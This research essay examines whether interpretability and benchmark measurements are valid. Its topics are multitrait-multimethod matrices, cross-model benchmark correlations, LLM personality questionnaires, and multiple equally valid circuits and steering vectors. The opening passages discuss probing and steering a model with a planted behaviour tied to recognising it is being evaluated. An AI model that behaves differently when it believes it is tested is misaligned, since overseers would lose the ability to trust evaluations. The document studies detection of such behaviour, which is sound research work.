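No method worked reliably. The best probe's median was below .692, the 95th percentile for 12 directions unrelated to evaluation. The Jacobian Lens did slightly better than that, but its score is for the best of 22 versions, which was chosen on the same benchmarks. The oracle's score is also for the best of 18 versions, and the best version without the oracle's special training still reached .580.

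The main results compare each method with the symbol but not with the other methods, so they do not provide the same-trait, different-method values of a matrix. The benchmark scores show why those values could mislead. All four methods in the table did well on BBH, where every prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make" and that first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of .973. Methods that detected only the format of the prompt would agree with each other and with the planted label, without detecting any recognition of a test. The ranking of the methods changed on the other benchmarks, with the best probe far better than the oracle on WildChat and far worse on EvalAwareBench.

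Two closely related probes also differed. Donnelly and colleagues trained both on the same passages, some of which included the model's remark that a question looked like a test item. The difference-in-means probe had a median AUC of .642, while the trained classifier had .477. Correlating the methods' scores across prompts would show whether the scores are mostly noise or share a bias. If two methods' scores correlated strongly with each other but weakly with the symbol, the methods would be measuring something else in common.

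A direction can influence the planted behaviour without indicating when the behaviour will occur. Of the directions that Donnelly and colleagues tried for steering, the one from the 16 prompt pairs worked best. Adding it raised the rate of the symbol on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 5.0% to 40.8%. But when used as a probe, the same direction performed close to chance on three of the four benchmarks in the table.

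The planted label is an imperfect measure. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated reduced the symbol to below 1% on every benchmark, which suggests that the symbol depends on evaluation. But across prompts, the symbol was positively correlated with the original model's remarks that a question looked like a test item (a rank correlation of .42) and slightly negatively correlated with its remarks that the user intended to evaluate it (−.09). The symbol may therefore track the format of a question more than a general awareness of being tested. A method that detected awareness of the user's intentions would score badly against this label even if it worked perfectly.

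### Testing the matrix itself

Networks with known circuits could also show whether the multitrait-multimethod matrix works. If it does, circuits that meet Campbell and Fiske's criteria should be correct more often than circuits that do not. A researcher could test this in five steps:

1. Train a set of networks that each contain several known circuits, some sharing many components and others sharing none.
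2. Apply several circuit-finding methods to every task in every network, including pairs of methods likely to share a bias.
3. Fill a matrix for each network and record which circuits meet each criterion.
4. Compare every circuit with the true one.
5. Check whether meeting the criteria predicts correctness better than a simpler measure does, such as faithfulness or stability across prompts.

Building the circuits would also remove an ambiguity that affects every matrix from an ordinary network. When one method finds overlapping circuits for two tasks, the researcher would know how much the true circuits overlap and could attribute any further overlap to the method.

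The most important result would be how often incorrect circuits pass. Suppose half the circuits are correct, and 80% of correct circuits and 30% of incorrect ones meet the criteria. A circuit that passes is then correct with probability .40 ÷ (.40 + .15) = .73. If shared bias allows 60% of incorrect circuits to pass, that probability falls to .57, and the matrix adds little to the initial probability of .50.

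None of the studies above runs this experiment. Gupta and colleagues come closest, because they applied five methods to 16 networks with known circuits. They could use their existing results to check whether the methods agree more on the networks where the methods are more accurate. But each network performs only one task, so there is no second circuit for testing discriminant validity. They suggest training networks with several circuits as future work. For probes, Mechanistic Validity includes a multitrait-multimethod table in its case study, but the table has a question mark in place of every comparison.

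Success on small built networks would not guarantee success on large trained ones, partly because a method can do worse on larger networks. In the study by Heap and colleagues, label scores separated trained from random networks better at 70 million weights than at 6.9 billion. Gupta and colleagues regard their benchmark as a worst-case test, arguing that methods that fail on such simple networks will also fail on the largest models. Their own results cast some doubt on this, since plain EAP may have failed because of the unusually small gradients.

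Built networks may also favour methods that share their designers' assumptions. Gupta and colleagues assign each step of an algorithm to particular components, which suits methods that look for important components. A network trained in the ordinary way might spread one step over many components, or include several components that can each perform it. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, raises this objection to known-answer tests in general. Researchers who test their tools on simple cases of their own design may develop tools that find only the simple mechanisms they already expect. Knowing the answer can also influence how they interpret the results.

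Lindsay recommends testing tools on trained networks whose mechanisms nobody knows. The researcher applies a tool, derives a hypothesis from the result, and tests it with a new experiment on the same network. The matrix could be tested the same way, by checking whether circuits that meet its criteria predict the effects of new interventions better than circuits that don't. These interventions would have to differ from the ones used to build the matrix, or a shared bias could affect both the matrix and the test.

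## Surveys that correlate scores across many models

Correlating scores across whole models, as psychologists do across people, answers a different question from correlating them across the attention heads of one network. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, by Desai, Truong and colleagues, compares whole models. Its behavioural scores record what models answer, not the internal mechanisms that produce the answers.

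### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

A benchmark is a set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Desai and colleagues ran 56 benchmarks on 53 instruction-tuned models. They grouped the benchmarks by what each is meant to measure, according to its own paper, and gave each group a label, the assigned concept. For some benchmarks, they took the label from HELM, an earlier collection of benchmarks. They used four capability concepts, including reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety concepts, including bias, privacy and refusal of harmful requests. The labels are broad. "Bias", for example, covers both stereotyped answers about ambiguous situations and unequal predictions of people's incomes.

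A full matrix requires every concept to be measured in every format, which existing benchmarks do not do. Desai and colleagues therefore compared all same-concept pairs with all different-concept pairs, regardless of format. Some same-concept pairs also share a format, which can raise their average correlation.

For each pair, they computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of the models. They first excluded four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four on which scores depended on following the answer format. One of these, bAbI, asked for one-word answers, but 52 of its 1,000 items needed two words, and 47 models got all 52 wrong. On ten of the remaining benchmarks, the rankings agreed well with HELM's (average correlation .74), but only three models appeared in both datasets, so this is weak evidence that the full rankings are reliable.

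Desai and colleagues summarise their main results as differences between average correlations:

| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept, minus different capability concepts (without summarisation) | .00 |
| Same capability concept, minus same safety concept | .29 |
| Same bias benchmark for race and gender, minus different benchmarks for the same group | .72 |
| BBQ accuracy with reasoning, minus BBQ accuracy with other bias benchmarks | .15 |

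The first row shows a failure of discrimination. Model rankings from two reasoning benchmarks are no more similar than rankings from a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. General ability may drive performance on all of them, and Desai and colleagues suggest removing the dimension along which the scores vary most before comparing concepts. Safety benchmarks show a failure of convergence, since scores on many benchmarks with the same label barely correlate.

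Refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) show how a general tendency can link two traits. Suppose that a model's refusal score is d + b, where d is its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and b is its general inclination to refuse. Its score for answering harmless requests is then d − b, and the covariance of the two scores is:

covariance = variance of d − variance of b

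The average correlation was −.42. On this account, the models differed more in how readily they refused than in how well they distinguished the requests.

### Format, concept and the case of BBQ

Desai and colleagues tested for method effects by predicting the correlation between each pair among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a score format. With three formats (multiple choice, free response with exact matching, and free response scored by a language model), the coefficient was .275 for sharing a format and .138 for sharing a concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks with and without a language-model judge, the format coefficient rose to .526 and the concept coefficient fell to −.058.

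The second result is weaker than it looks, because every benchmark with a judge in this analysis measures refusal, and only one refusal benchmark has no judge. Benchmarks that share a format therefore nearly always measure the same kind of thing, either safety or capability. The one exception, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark, clustered with the other multiple-choice benchmarks instead of with the other refusal benchmarks. This suggests that format matters, but one benchmark is not enough to separate format from concept across the whole set.

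The bias benchmarks provide a better test, because several have separate scores for race and gender. If race and gender are the traits and the benchmarks are the methods, the difference of .72 compares different-trait, same-method values with same-trait, different-method values. In the simple model of trait share t, method share m and trait correlation r:

(r × t) + m − t = .72, so m = .72 + t × (1 − r)

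The method share would be at least .72, a rough estimate from averaged rank correlations. "Method" here includes each benchmark's definition of bias as well as its format.

BBQ accuracy is the clearest case of a benchmark that may not measure what its label suggests. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy's average absolute correlation was .15 higher with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks (95% interval .07 to .23). As a control, Desai and colleagues ran the same test on OR-Bench, a benchmark of over-refusal, and found that it correlated much more strongly with benchmarks of its own concept than with those of any capability concept.

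The comparison for BBQ is easier to pass when bias benchmarks correlate weakly with each other, so some of the .15 may reflect flaws in those benchmarks. The comparison also doesn't show that any model uses the same components for BBQ and for reasoning. Models that do well on one could do well on the other because they are larger or had better training data.

### When the models hardly differ

Scores can be correlated across models only if they vary between models. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) gave a Big Five personality questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. They found that items adapted for language models could cover the intended traits adequately, while the original items, written for humans, did not. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores.

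If 3% were the reliability of a single answer and the rest were random error, a researcher would have to average about 75 answers per model to reach a reliability of .7. More answers would not remove a method effect, however, and a narrow range makes method effects more prominent. To see this, suppose that a score is the sum of a trait, a method effect and random error, that the last two each have a variance of 1, and that the traits are unrelated:

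| Variance of each trait among the models | Same trait, different methods | Different traits, same method |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | .67 | .17 |
| 1 | .33 | .33 |
| 0.25 | .11 | .44 |

Although the instruments are equally good in every row, they easily meet Campbell and Fiske's third criterion in a varied sample and fail it badly in a uniform one. This makes it hard to interpret the correlations of .92 or more among four of the Big Five traits in Zierahn and colleagues' data. The models may have one broad disposition instead of four, or they may differ so little that most of the variation in scores comes from the questionnaire itself. Either way, the scores do not distinguish models as they distinguish people, which supports Zierahn and colleagues' conclusion that the scores do not measure an equivalent of human personality.

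Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated trait from method directly. Their inventory includes statements such as "I worry about things", which indicate neuroticism, and reversed ones such as "I keep my cool". A neurotic respondent agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, whereas one who favours high numbers agrees with both. Measured from the midpoint of the scale, the average answers are:

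- Ordinary items: trait + bias
- Reversed items: −trait + bias

The covariance of the two averages is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. If the averages vary equally, the bias accounts for (1 + correlation) ÷ 2 of their variance. For neuroticism, the correlation was −.82 among 20,993 people and .68 among 56 models, so bias accounted for 9% of the variance between people and 84% between models. Across all five traits, the range was 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models. The bias was weaker in the ten proprietary models than in the open ones, so the newest systems may show less of it.

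Interpretability researchers could use this design for steering. If a vector controls honesty, adding and subtracting it should change honesty in opposite directions, while general damage to the network should change the score the same way. Half the difference between the two effects would estimate the vector's directional effect, and half their sum would estimate the damage, provided both are roughly proportional to small changes.

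A consistent pattern across models does not show that different methods agree. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found five factors in models' self-descriptions, and the scores hardly changed between runs (r of at least .965). But direct questions and short scenarios targeting the same dimensions ranked the 25 models in unrelated ways (average correlation −.067).

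### Models that descend from one another

Models built by the same team from similar data are not independent cases. Desai and colleagues allowed for this with a cluster bootstrap that resamples whole model families instead of single models. The confidence intervals therefore reflect the number of families as well as the number of models.

The survey groups its 53 models into 31 families. Most families are generations of a product, so Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5 count as separate families although Alibaba made both. The precision of a correlation depends on how many of the models are independent. Correlations between unrelated scores vary around zero with a standard deviation of about .14 for 53 independent models, .18 for 31 and .27 for 15. If only the survey's 15 developers were independent of each other, a correlation of .40 would be weak evidence of a relation.

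A researcher can also leave out one family at a time. When the study of 25 models dropped each of its 17 developers in turn, at least 90% of the items stayed with their original factor. Only the verbosity factor changed considerably, when the study dropped OpenAI's four models (its similarity to the original was .611, where 1 means identical). That factor may partly describe how OpenAI's models differ from the rest.

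Company names are an imperfect guide to ancestry, since developers train on much of the same text and sometimes on the outputs of other companies' models. PhyloLM, a method by Yax and colleagues, infers ancestry from behaviour. It treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of the reply as a variant of that gene, then calculates a genetic distance between models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared these distances with its own similarity measure on 30 models. The two measures ranked pairs of models differently, so measured relatedness also depends on the method.

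Linguists have the same problem with related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a hierarchical model that splits each language's features into a part shared by its family and a part specific to the language, and estimates correlations separately at each level. In its example, the position of affixes correlated with the position of adpositions (words such as "in" or "under") across families, but the data could not show whether they also correlated within families. The same method applied to neural networks could show that two mechanisms occur together only because certain developers' models have both.

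### Scoring the same mechanism in every model

A survey of scores from interpretability tools would first need a trait with a counterpart in every model. A benchmark provides one by giving every model the same questions, but attention heads do not match up across networks. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways in which mechanisms in two networks can correspond. They can do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, occupy similar positions, connect to other components in similar ways, or correspond to similar regions of the weights or activations. A researcher has to choose one of these before scoring the models.

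Trott tested two of them on 1-back attention heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. The networks were Pythia models of four sizes, each trained with nine random seeds. A head's score is its average attention to the preceding token, and the highest score in a network measures how far that network has developed such a head. The heads typically emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, at every size. Their positions varied much more, even between networks of the same size, so matching networks by position alone would miss the clear similarity in timing.

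The growth curves correlated at .99 on average between networks of the same size and at .95 between networks of different sizes. These correlations need a baseline, because any two quantities that stay low early in training and then rise will correlate strongly. A different-trait comparison, using curves for a different kind of head, would provide one. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study does not establish that they do the same job.

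A matrix across models would need at least two such traits and two methods. For example, the traits could be how much each model depends on its IOI heads and on its subject-verb agreement heads, with each measured by ablation and by a tool that does not intervene. The scores must also be comparable across models. A raw logit difference may be larger in one model only because its logits vary more, and large models may score higher on every trait.

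The most serious practical obstacle is finding enough models. Suppose the true same-trait correlation is .60 and the baseline is .40. A study would need about 220 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if we treat the correlations as coming from separate samples. Averaging over several traits would reduce this number, but Li and Subramani's comparison of circuits covered only five models. Available models are also not a random sample, as Trott notes, because developers build them for particular commercial or research purposes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that most work in the field concerns just three broad kinds of model.

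### Between models and within a model

Even a perfect survey might reveal nothing about how any one model works. The psychologist Peter Molenaar made this argument about people in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004). Skilled typists are faster and more accurate than beginners, so speed and accuracy correlate positively across people. But each typist makes more mistakes when hurrying, so the correlation within a person is negative. In *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, Molenaar and Cynthia Campbell (not the Campbell of the matrix) argue that analyses of differences between people apply to individuals only under strict conditions. Broadly, everyone must follow the same statistical process, and that process must not change over time.

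Molenaar illustrates the difference with Cattell's data box, whose three sides are people, variables and occasions. One slice compares people on a single occasion, and another follows one person over many. For networks, the sides would be models, measurements and prompts. A trained network meets the second condition, stability across occasions, more easily than a person does, because its weights stay fixed from one prompt to the next. It is doubtful that networks meet the first condition, similarity across individuals, because they differ in size, data and architecture and may solve a task in different ways.

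Idris, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, found such a reversal with an internal measure, the cosine gap, which is how much more alike a model's vectors are for translations of the same sentence than for sentences in general. They trained three multilingual models to find names and dates in one African language and tested them on another. Within each model, language pairs with a larger gap tended to have better transfer, with correlations of .37 to .60 over 132 pairs. When they pooled the pairs from all three models, the correlation was −.18.

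The reversal occurred because AfriBERTa, the model with the largest average gap, had the worst average performance. AfriBERTa was also the smallest model and was trained on only six of the 12 languages. Cosine sizes may also not be comparable across networks. Three models are too few to establish a general relation between models, but a researcher who had only the pooled correlation would have got the sign wrong for every model in the study.

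A correlation across models can also miss a mechanism. Suppose every model in a survey has equally strong 1-back heads. Their strength would correlate with nothing, even if removing them ruined every model's performance. Or half the models might perform IOI mainly with attention heads and half mainly with MLP blocks, in which case the average relation between head scores and accuracy would describe neither group. A correlation over prompts inside one network is at the right level, but it still doesn't show what causes the output without an intervention.

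Many interpretability claims concern one network, such as the claim that 26 heads perform IOI in GPT-2 Small, or that a certain direction makes a deployed model more honest. A survey can help check the tool used to support such a claim, for example by showing that a probe's scores follow the model's size whatever the concept, and it can suggest what to look for. But the evidence for the claim itself has to come from repeated measurements and interventions on that network.

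Other claims concern networks in general, such as the universality hypothesis that different networks learn similar features and circuits, or Trott's finding about when 1-back heads form. These claims require a survey, because studying GPT-2 Small alone cannot show how common its mechanisms are. Comparing scores across models directly tests a claim that larger models form a certain head earlier, because that claim is about differences between models. To test a claim that all language models perform IOI in the same way, researchers must first identify the mechanism separately in each network and then compare the results.

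Borsboom and Haslbeck, in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, look for ways to use formal theories to connect phenomena within individuals to phenomena between them. Interpretability researchers have an advantage because they can repeat an experiment on many copies of a network, changing one feature of its training at a time. For instance, they could ablate the strongest 1-back head in each of Trott's 36 Pythia networks and measure the effect on the same prompts. Each result would describe one network, and the spread of the results would show how far the finding generalises to networks of that kind.

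## Proofs and demonstrations that more than one explanation can fit

Researchers who use a multitrait-multimethod matrix treat disagreement between methods as a flaw in the measurement, which makes sense if each trait has one true score. If a questionnaire and a teacher's rating give different scores for a pupil's honesty, at least one of them is wrong. But a neural network may contain several circuits that can each perform a task, in which case two methods can select different circuits without either being wrong.

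Suppose four circuits with no components in common can each perform a task, and two methods each pick one of the four at random. They pick the same circuit a quarter of the time, so their average Jaccard index is 0.25, close to the 0.23 that Li and Subramani found between EAP-IG and RelP. If one method instead always picks the first circuit and the other always picks the second, both methods are perfectly reliable and their overlap is 0. The matrix would correctly show that the difference comes from the methods, but that would not mean one of the circuits is false.

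### Backup heads

The backup name movers in GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit are a simple example of such redundancy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main name movers normally add 3 to the logit difference and the backups add nothing, but the backups add 2 once an experimenter removes the main heads. Direct logit attribution gives the main heads a score of 3, while ablation gives them a score of 1 because the logit difference falls only from 3 to 2. Both scores are right, because direct logit attribution measures how much the heads contribute and ablation measures how necessary they are.

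The backups score 0 under attribution and 0 if the experimenter ablates them alone. If the experimenter has already removed the main heads, the backups score 2. Whether the backups belong to the circuit depends on whether "circuit" means the heads that normally do the job or all the heads that can do it.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations of a network meet the field's own criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Such a network is small enough for a program to check every possible circuit. XOR can also be computed by several algorithms, including these two:

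- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two algorithms produce the same outputs through different intermediate steps. For example, when both inputs are 1, "A or B" is 1 in the first algorithm, but both bracketed steps of the second are 0.

Méloux and colleagues searched in two directions. Starting from circuits, they looked for ones that gave the right answer on every test input with the rest of the network removed, then for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate whose value always matched the neuron's activity. Starting from algorithms, they looked for groups of neurons that could represent an algorithm's intermediate steps with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, the measure Sutter and colleagues used for their alignment maps.

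The first search found 85 perfect circuits and 45,543 interpretations of them, an average of 535.8 per circuit. The second tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect ways to place them in the network, including some for each algorithm.

A single neuron can have several interpretations because its activity is a continuous number. Suppose its activity is .1 when inputs A and B are both 0, .5 when only one of them is 1, and .9 when both are 1. The neuron computes "A or B" if the researcher counts anything above .3 as "on", and "A and B" if the cut-off is .7. The later neurons may be consistent with more than one interpretation.

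As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one interpretation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second.

These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. The search counted every perfect circuit separately, even when two differed by only one idle connection. The number of explanations also fell when a network had to learn up to four logic gates at once, and language models learn far more tasks than that. Still, one network that two different algorithms fit perfectly is enough to show that the criteria do not guarantee a unique answer.

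Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They could not search the earlier layers, but any valid circuit there could continue into any of the 3,209, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least that many.

They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would solve the problem, because a completely different explanation may need only one more neuron. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to meet several complementary criteria, which is close to Campbell and Fiske's idea of convergent validity. They also note that scientists sometimes accept such ambiguity, as with Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but lead to the same predictions.

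### Equally accurate circuits in GPT-2

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports similar ambiguity in a pretrained language model. Its method finds one circuit for a task, then searches again with a penalty on every connection the first circuit used. For IOI in GPT-2, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit ranked the correct name above the other name on every prompt. The two circuits shared 96 connections (a Jaccard index of 0.041), while random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. On the other benchmark tasks, pairs of circuits with accuracies above 91% had Jaccard indices of 0.05 to 0.11.

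The paper also proves that such circuits must exist under certain assumptions. If the network is approximately linear near its current state, each connection adds a fixed amount to the output, and a circuit's output is the sum of its connections' contributions. The number of possible circuits doubles with each added connection, so many sums must nearly coincide. With 20 connections, there are 1,048,576 possible circuits. If all their sums lie between −100 and 100, that range contains only 200,000 intervals of width 0.001, so some circuits must have sums within 0.001 of each other. Such small differences do not change the answer as long as the right name scores higher than the alternatives by a clear margin.

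The experiments also provide evidence that the circuits share a common core. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits for IOI. This criterion is strict, because a connection that each search finds 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20. Yet those 11 connections alone achieved over 90% accuracy. Three of them, which lead from the input through the first MLP block and one late attention head to the output, achieved 86.7%.

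The paper argues that even these three are dispensable, since the full network remained at least 99.8% accurate when any one of them was removed. But its accuracy fell to about 31% when any two were removed. When the search excluded all three, it found no circuit above 80% accuracy for the whole task, although it found good circuits for each order of the two names separately. So although the circuits overlap little overall, they may nearly agree on the few connections that matter most.

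The paper distinguishes its alternative circuits from backup heads, arguing that the alternatives are already active when the network runs normally. Its main test cannot establish this, because testing one circuit involves removing nearly all of the other, and removing the main name movers activates the backup heads.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested small groups of neurons in three language models, using questions that take two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and copied in their activity from a run on the first step alone. This usually made the model prefer the first step's answer ("Simba") to the final answer ("Scar"). Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

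In the Lion King example, one model needed only four neurons, while the others needed seven and eight. For some of the questions where all 12 neurons together changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it too. This was true of 3 of 10 such questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama 3.2 1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma 3 1B. It was more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the results.

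Some of these subsets may only disrupt the right answer. Copying in activity from an unrelated question typically removed 85% to 92% of the model's preference for that answer. Two subsets can therefore both break a weak preference without being two ways of representing Simba.

### Steering vectors that point in different directions

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a similar argument about directions. For a small push, the effect of steering is approximately:

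change in logits ≈ α × J × v

Here v is the steering vector, α is its strength, and J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each logit changes with each activation. If the later layers ignore some direction v₀, then J × v₀ = 0, and adding it to the steering vector makes no difference:

J × (v + v₀) = J × v

The same is true of any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect. For example, if the output depends only on the first of two activations, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 3) steer identically, although their cosine similarity is only .32.

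The proposition assumes that the network is smooth enough for the linear approximation, that the prompts are varied enough to reveal different levels of the trait, and that steering has some effect. It also assumes that activations can move in some direction v₀ without changing the output. Such a direction may not exist, because a model has far more logits than activations in a layer, but Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that large models respond to relatively few directions in practice. Since J changes with the prompt, v₀ must leave the output unchanged on every prompt. Shafran and Geva found that the sensitive directions varied with the text, so a component that has no effect on one prompt may have one on another.

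Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated how much of the space is ignored by measuring how many directions the activations vary along. They found 57 to 139, out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B and 2,048 in Qwen 2.5 3B. The estimate is weak because, as they acknowledge, the directions along which activations vary are not necessarily the ones that later layers use. They also used only 200 prompts, and if each prompt supplies one activation vector, the count cannot exceed 199 in any network.

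They then built difference-in-means vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in both models, and scored the steered text with classifiers. Adding a random direction at right angles to the steering vector changed the scores by .06 to .19 standard deviations on average, less than the .2 they treat as negligible.

However, these random directions had a length of 1, and the steering vectors may have been much longer. In another test, the added direction was as long as the steering vector. It shifted Qwen's logits 85% to 105% as much as steering did, and Llama's 54% to 84% as much. This direction clearly affected the later layers, even if the classifiers would not have detected the change.

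Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared the difference in means with the first principal component (the direction along which the activations vary most) as ways of building a vector from the same prompts. The table gives the cosine between the two vectors and the difference between their effects, in standard deviations.

| Trait | Llama: cosine | Llama: difference in effect | Qwen: cosine | Qwen: difference in effect |
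|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | .20 | .23 | .14 | .14 |
| Politeness | .32 | .09 | .27 | .25 |
| Sentiment | −.54 | .19 | .21 | .01 |
| Truthfulness | .08 | −.11 | −.32 | −.10 |
| Agreeableness | −.33 | −.07 | .24 | −.02 |

The two sentiment vectors in Llama point in largely opposite directions, but the texts steered with them received similar scores. The vectors may share a small component that controls sentiment. It is also possible that neither vector changed sentiment much, which the comparison can't rule out because it doesn't include scores for unsteered text.

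Another result counts against the claim of equivalence. In a test of different kinds of prompt, adding the extra direction changed truthfulness and agreeableness by about .7 standard deviations on the prompts most like those used to build the vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers. But the measure divides by the standard deviation, so noisier scores should make the measured effect smaller.

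The algebra therefore shows that different vectors can have the same effect, but the experiments don't establish how different they can be in real models. That possibility is still a good reason not to use cosines as the same-trait, different-method values of a matrix. A researcher could instead compare J × v for the two vectors across many prompts, which discards whatever has no effect in the later layers, or compare the vectors' effects on several behaviours.

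### Comparing what circuits do

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits with different parts do the same thing. In its main task, a language model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", some other tokens, and then "A B C", and has to continue with "D". The task is the same whether the tokens are common or rare, but the study found somewhat different circuits for each level of token frequency. In the largest of its five Pythia models, circuits for different levels overlapped by 0.37 on average, and circuits from repeated searches at the same level overlapped by only 0.39.

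To compare function, the study started with the connections common to all conditions, added those found at only one frequency level, and measured the gain in accuracy at every level:

transfer efficiency = average gain at other levels ÷ gain at the circuit's own level

If rare words had their own mechanism, the extra connections in the rare-word circuit should mainly help with rare words. Transfer efficiency, the gain at other levels divided by the gain at a circuit's own level, would then be low. In the largest model, the gain was .756 at a circuit's own level and .733 at the others, for a transfer efficiency of 97%. The lowest transfer efficiency in any model was 81%, so the extra connections were useful at every level.

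Whole circuits transferred less evenly. In the largest model, circuits for rarer tokens scored 92.1% on common tokens, while circuits for common tokens scored 71.7% on rarer ones. The study attributes this to the larger size of the rare-token circuits. It also swapped activity between runs at different frequency levels, and in all but the smallest model the output followed the swapped activity at least 94% of the time. But the swaps were made in late layers, where the network may already have computed the answer. They therefore show that the network represents the answer in the same way at every frequency level, but are weaker evidence about how it computes the answer.

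Other circuits fail this kind of test. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* made variants of four tasks by changing sentence structure, complexity or subject matter. It found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others, counting a failure only when performance fell by more than the normal variation between samples of prompts. In 43 of the 136 pairs of circuits, each circuit worked on the other's variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. The overlap between two circuits was a poor guide to whether they would pass. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs where both worked and 0.55 where only one did, though it fell to 0.45 where neither did.

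Functional comparison can also make two mechanisms look like one. The same paper mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit that handled both. That circuit reproduced 92% of the network's performance on addition and 70% on the box questions. Circuits found for each task separately scored −17% and 12% on the other task, so the single circuit had combined two mechanisms, which could not be seen from its performance alone.

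Agreement on the original task is also partly guaranteed. If two methods each add connections until their circuit matches the network on at least 90% of prompts, the two circuits must agree with each other on at least 80% of those prompts, whichever connections they contain. A matrix that compares circuits by function therefore needs tests that were not used to select them. Researchers could check whether the circuits make the same mistakes, transfer to new sentence structures, and respond alike to changes in input. The different-trait cells could hold the same comparisons between circuits for different tasks.

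The individual circuits still matter for some purposes. Removing a behaviour from a network requires finding every circuit that can produce it, and knowing that two circuits are equivalent does not help if the search missed a third.

### When two interpretations are equivalent

A functional comparison needs a definition of "the same". Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They estimate this without first working out what either interpretation is:

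1. Make variants of each network by changing components that have no effect on the task.
2. Check whether each network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Similarity here means how well a linear function can convert one set of activations into the other.
3. Repeat with new variants, and let p be the share of comparisons in which a network's own variant is closer.

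congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|

If the two networks have the same interpretation, the other network should be closer about as often as the variant is, so p is .5 and congruity is 1. If the variant is always closer, p is 1 and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and built 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged .43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and .01 between sorting and counting networks, so the measure also reflected degrees of similarity. For IOI, congruity averaged .73 within the GPT-2 family, .92 within the Pythia family and .13 between the two, which fits earlier reports that the families use different circuits.

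Their method compares networks, while the matrix compares methods applied to one network. A researcher could adapt it by treating each circuit as a claim about which components do not matter, making variants of the network that change only those components, and comparing the variants from two methods. All the variants would look alike because they come from the same network, so the researcher would need variants based on other tasks' circuits as a baseline.

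There is an obvious objection to all such definitions. With a loose enough standard, any two circuits are equivalent, and no disagreement between methods could ever count against them. If an interpretation says only that the network produces the right name, every accurate circuit implements it. Sun and Toneva acknowledge the problem and show how it enters their mathematics. In simplified form, they prove that:

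difference between interpretations ≤ looseness of both + difference between activations + approximation errors

An interpretation's looseness is the greatest distance between any two of its implementations. When this distance is large, similar activations no longer guarantee similar interpretations. At the other extreme, an interpretation that specifies every weight is equivalent only to itself. Sun and Toneva add that the level of comparison depends on the changes used to make the variants.

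The choice of standard greatly affects real results. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* repeated one of its IOI searches with two targets. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 0.06 when circuits only had to produce the right name, and by 0.34 when they had to match the full network's probabilities for every possible next word. Some of the apparent multiplicity therefore came from using a weak standard. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping all the outgoing connections of a selected component, instead of only the selected ones, raised the accuracy of the common core by 22 to 85 percentage points.

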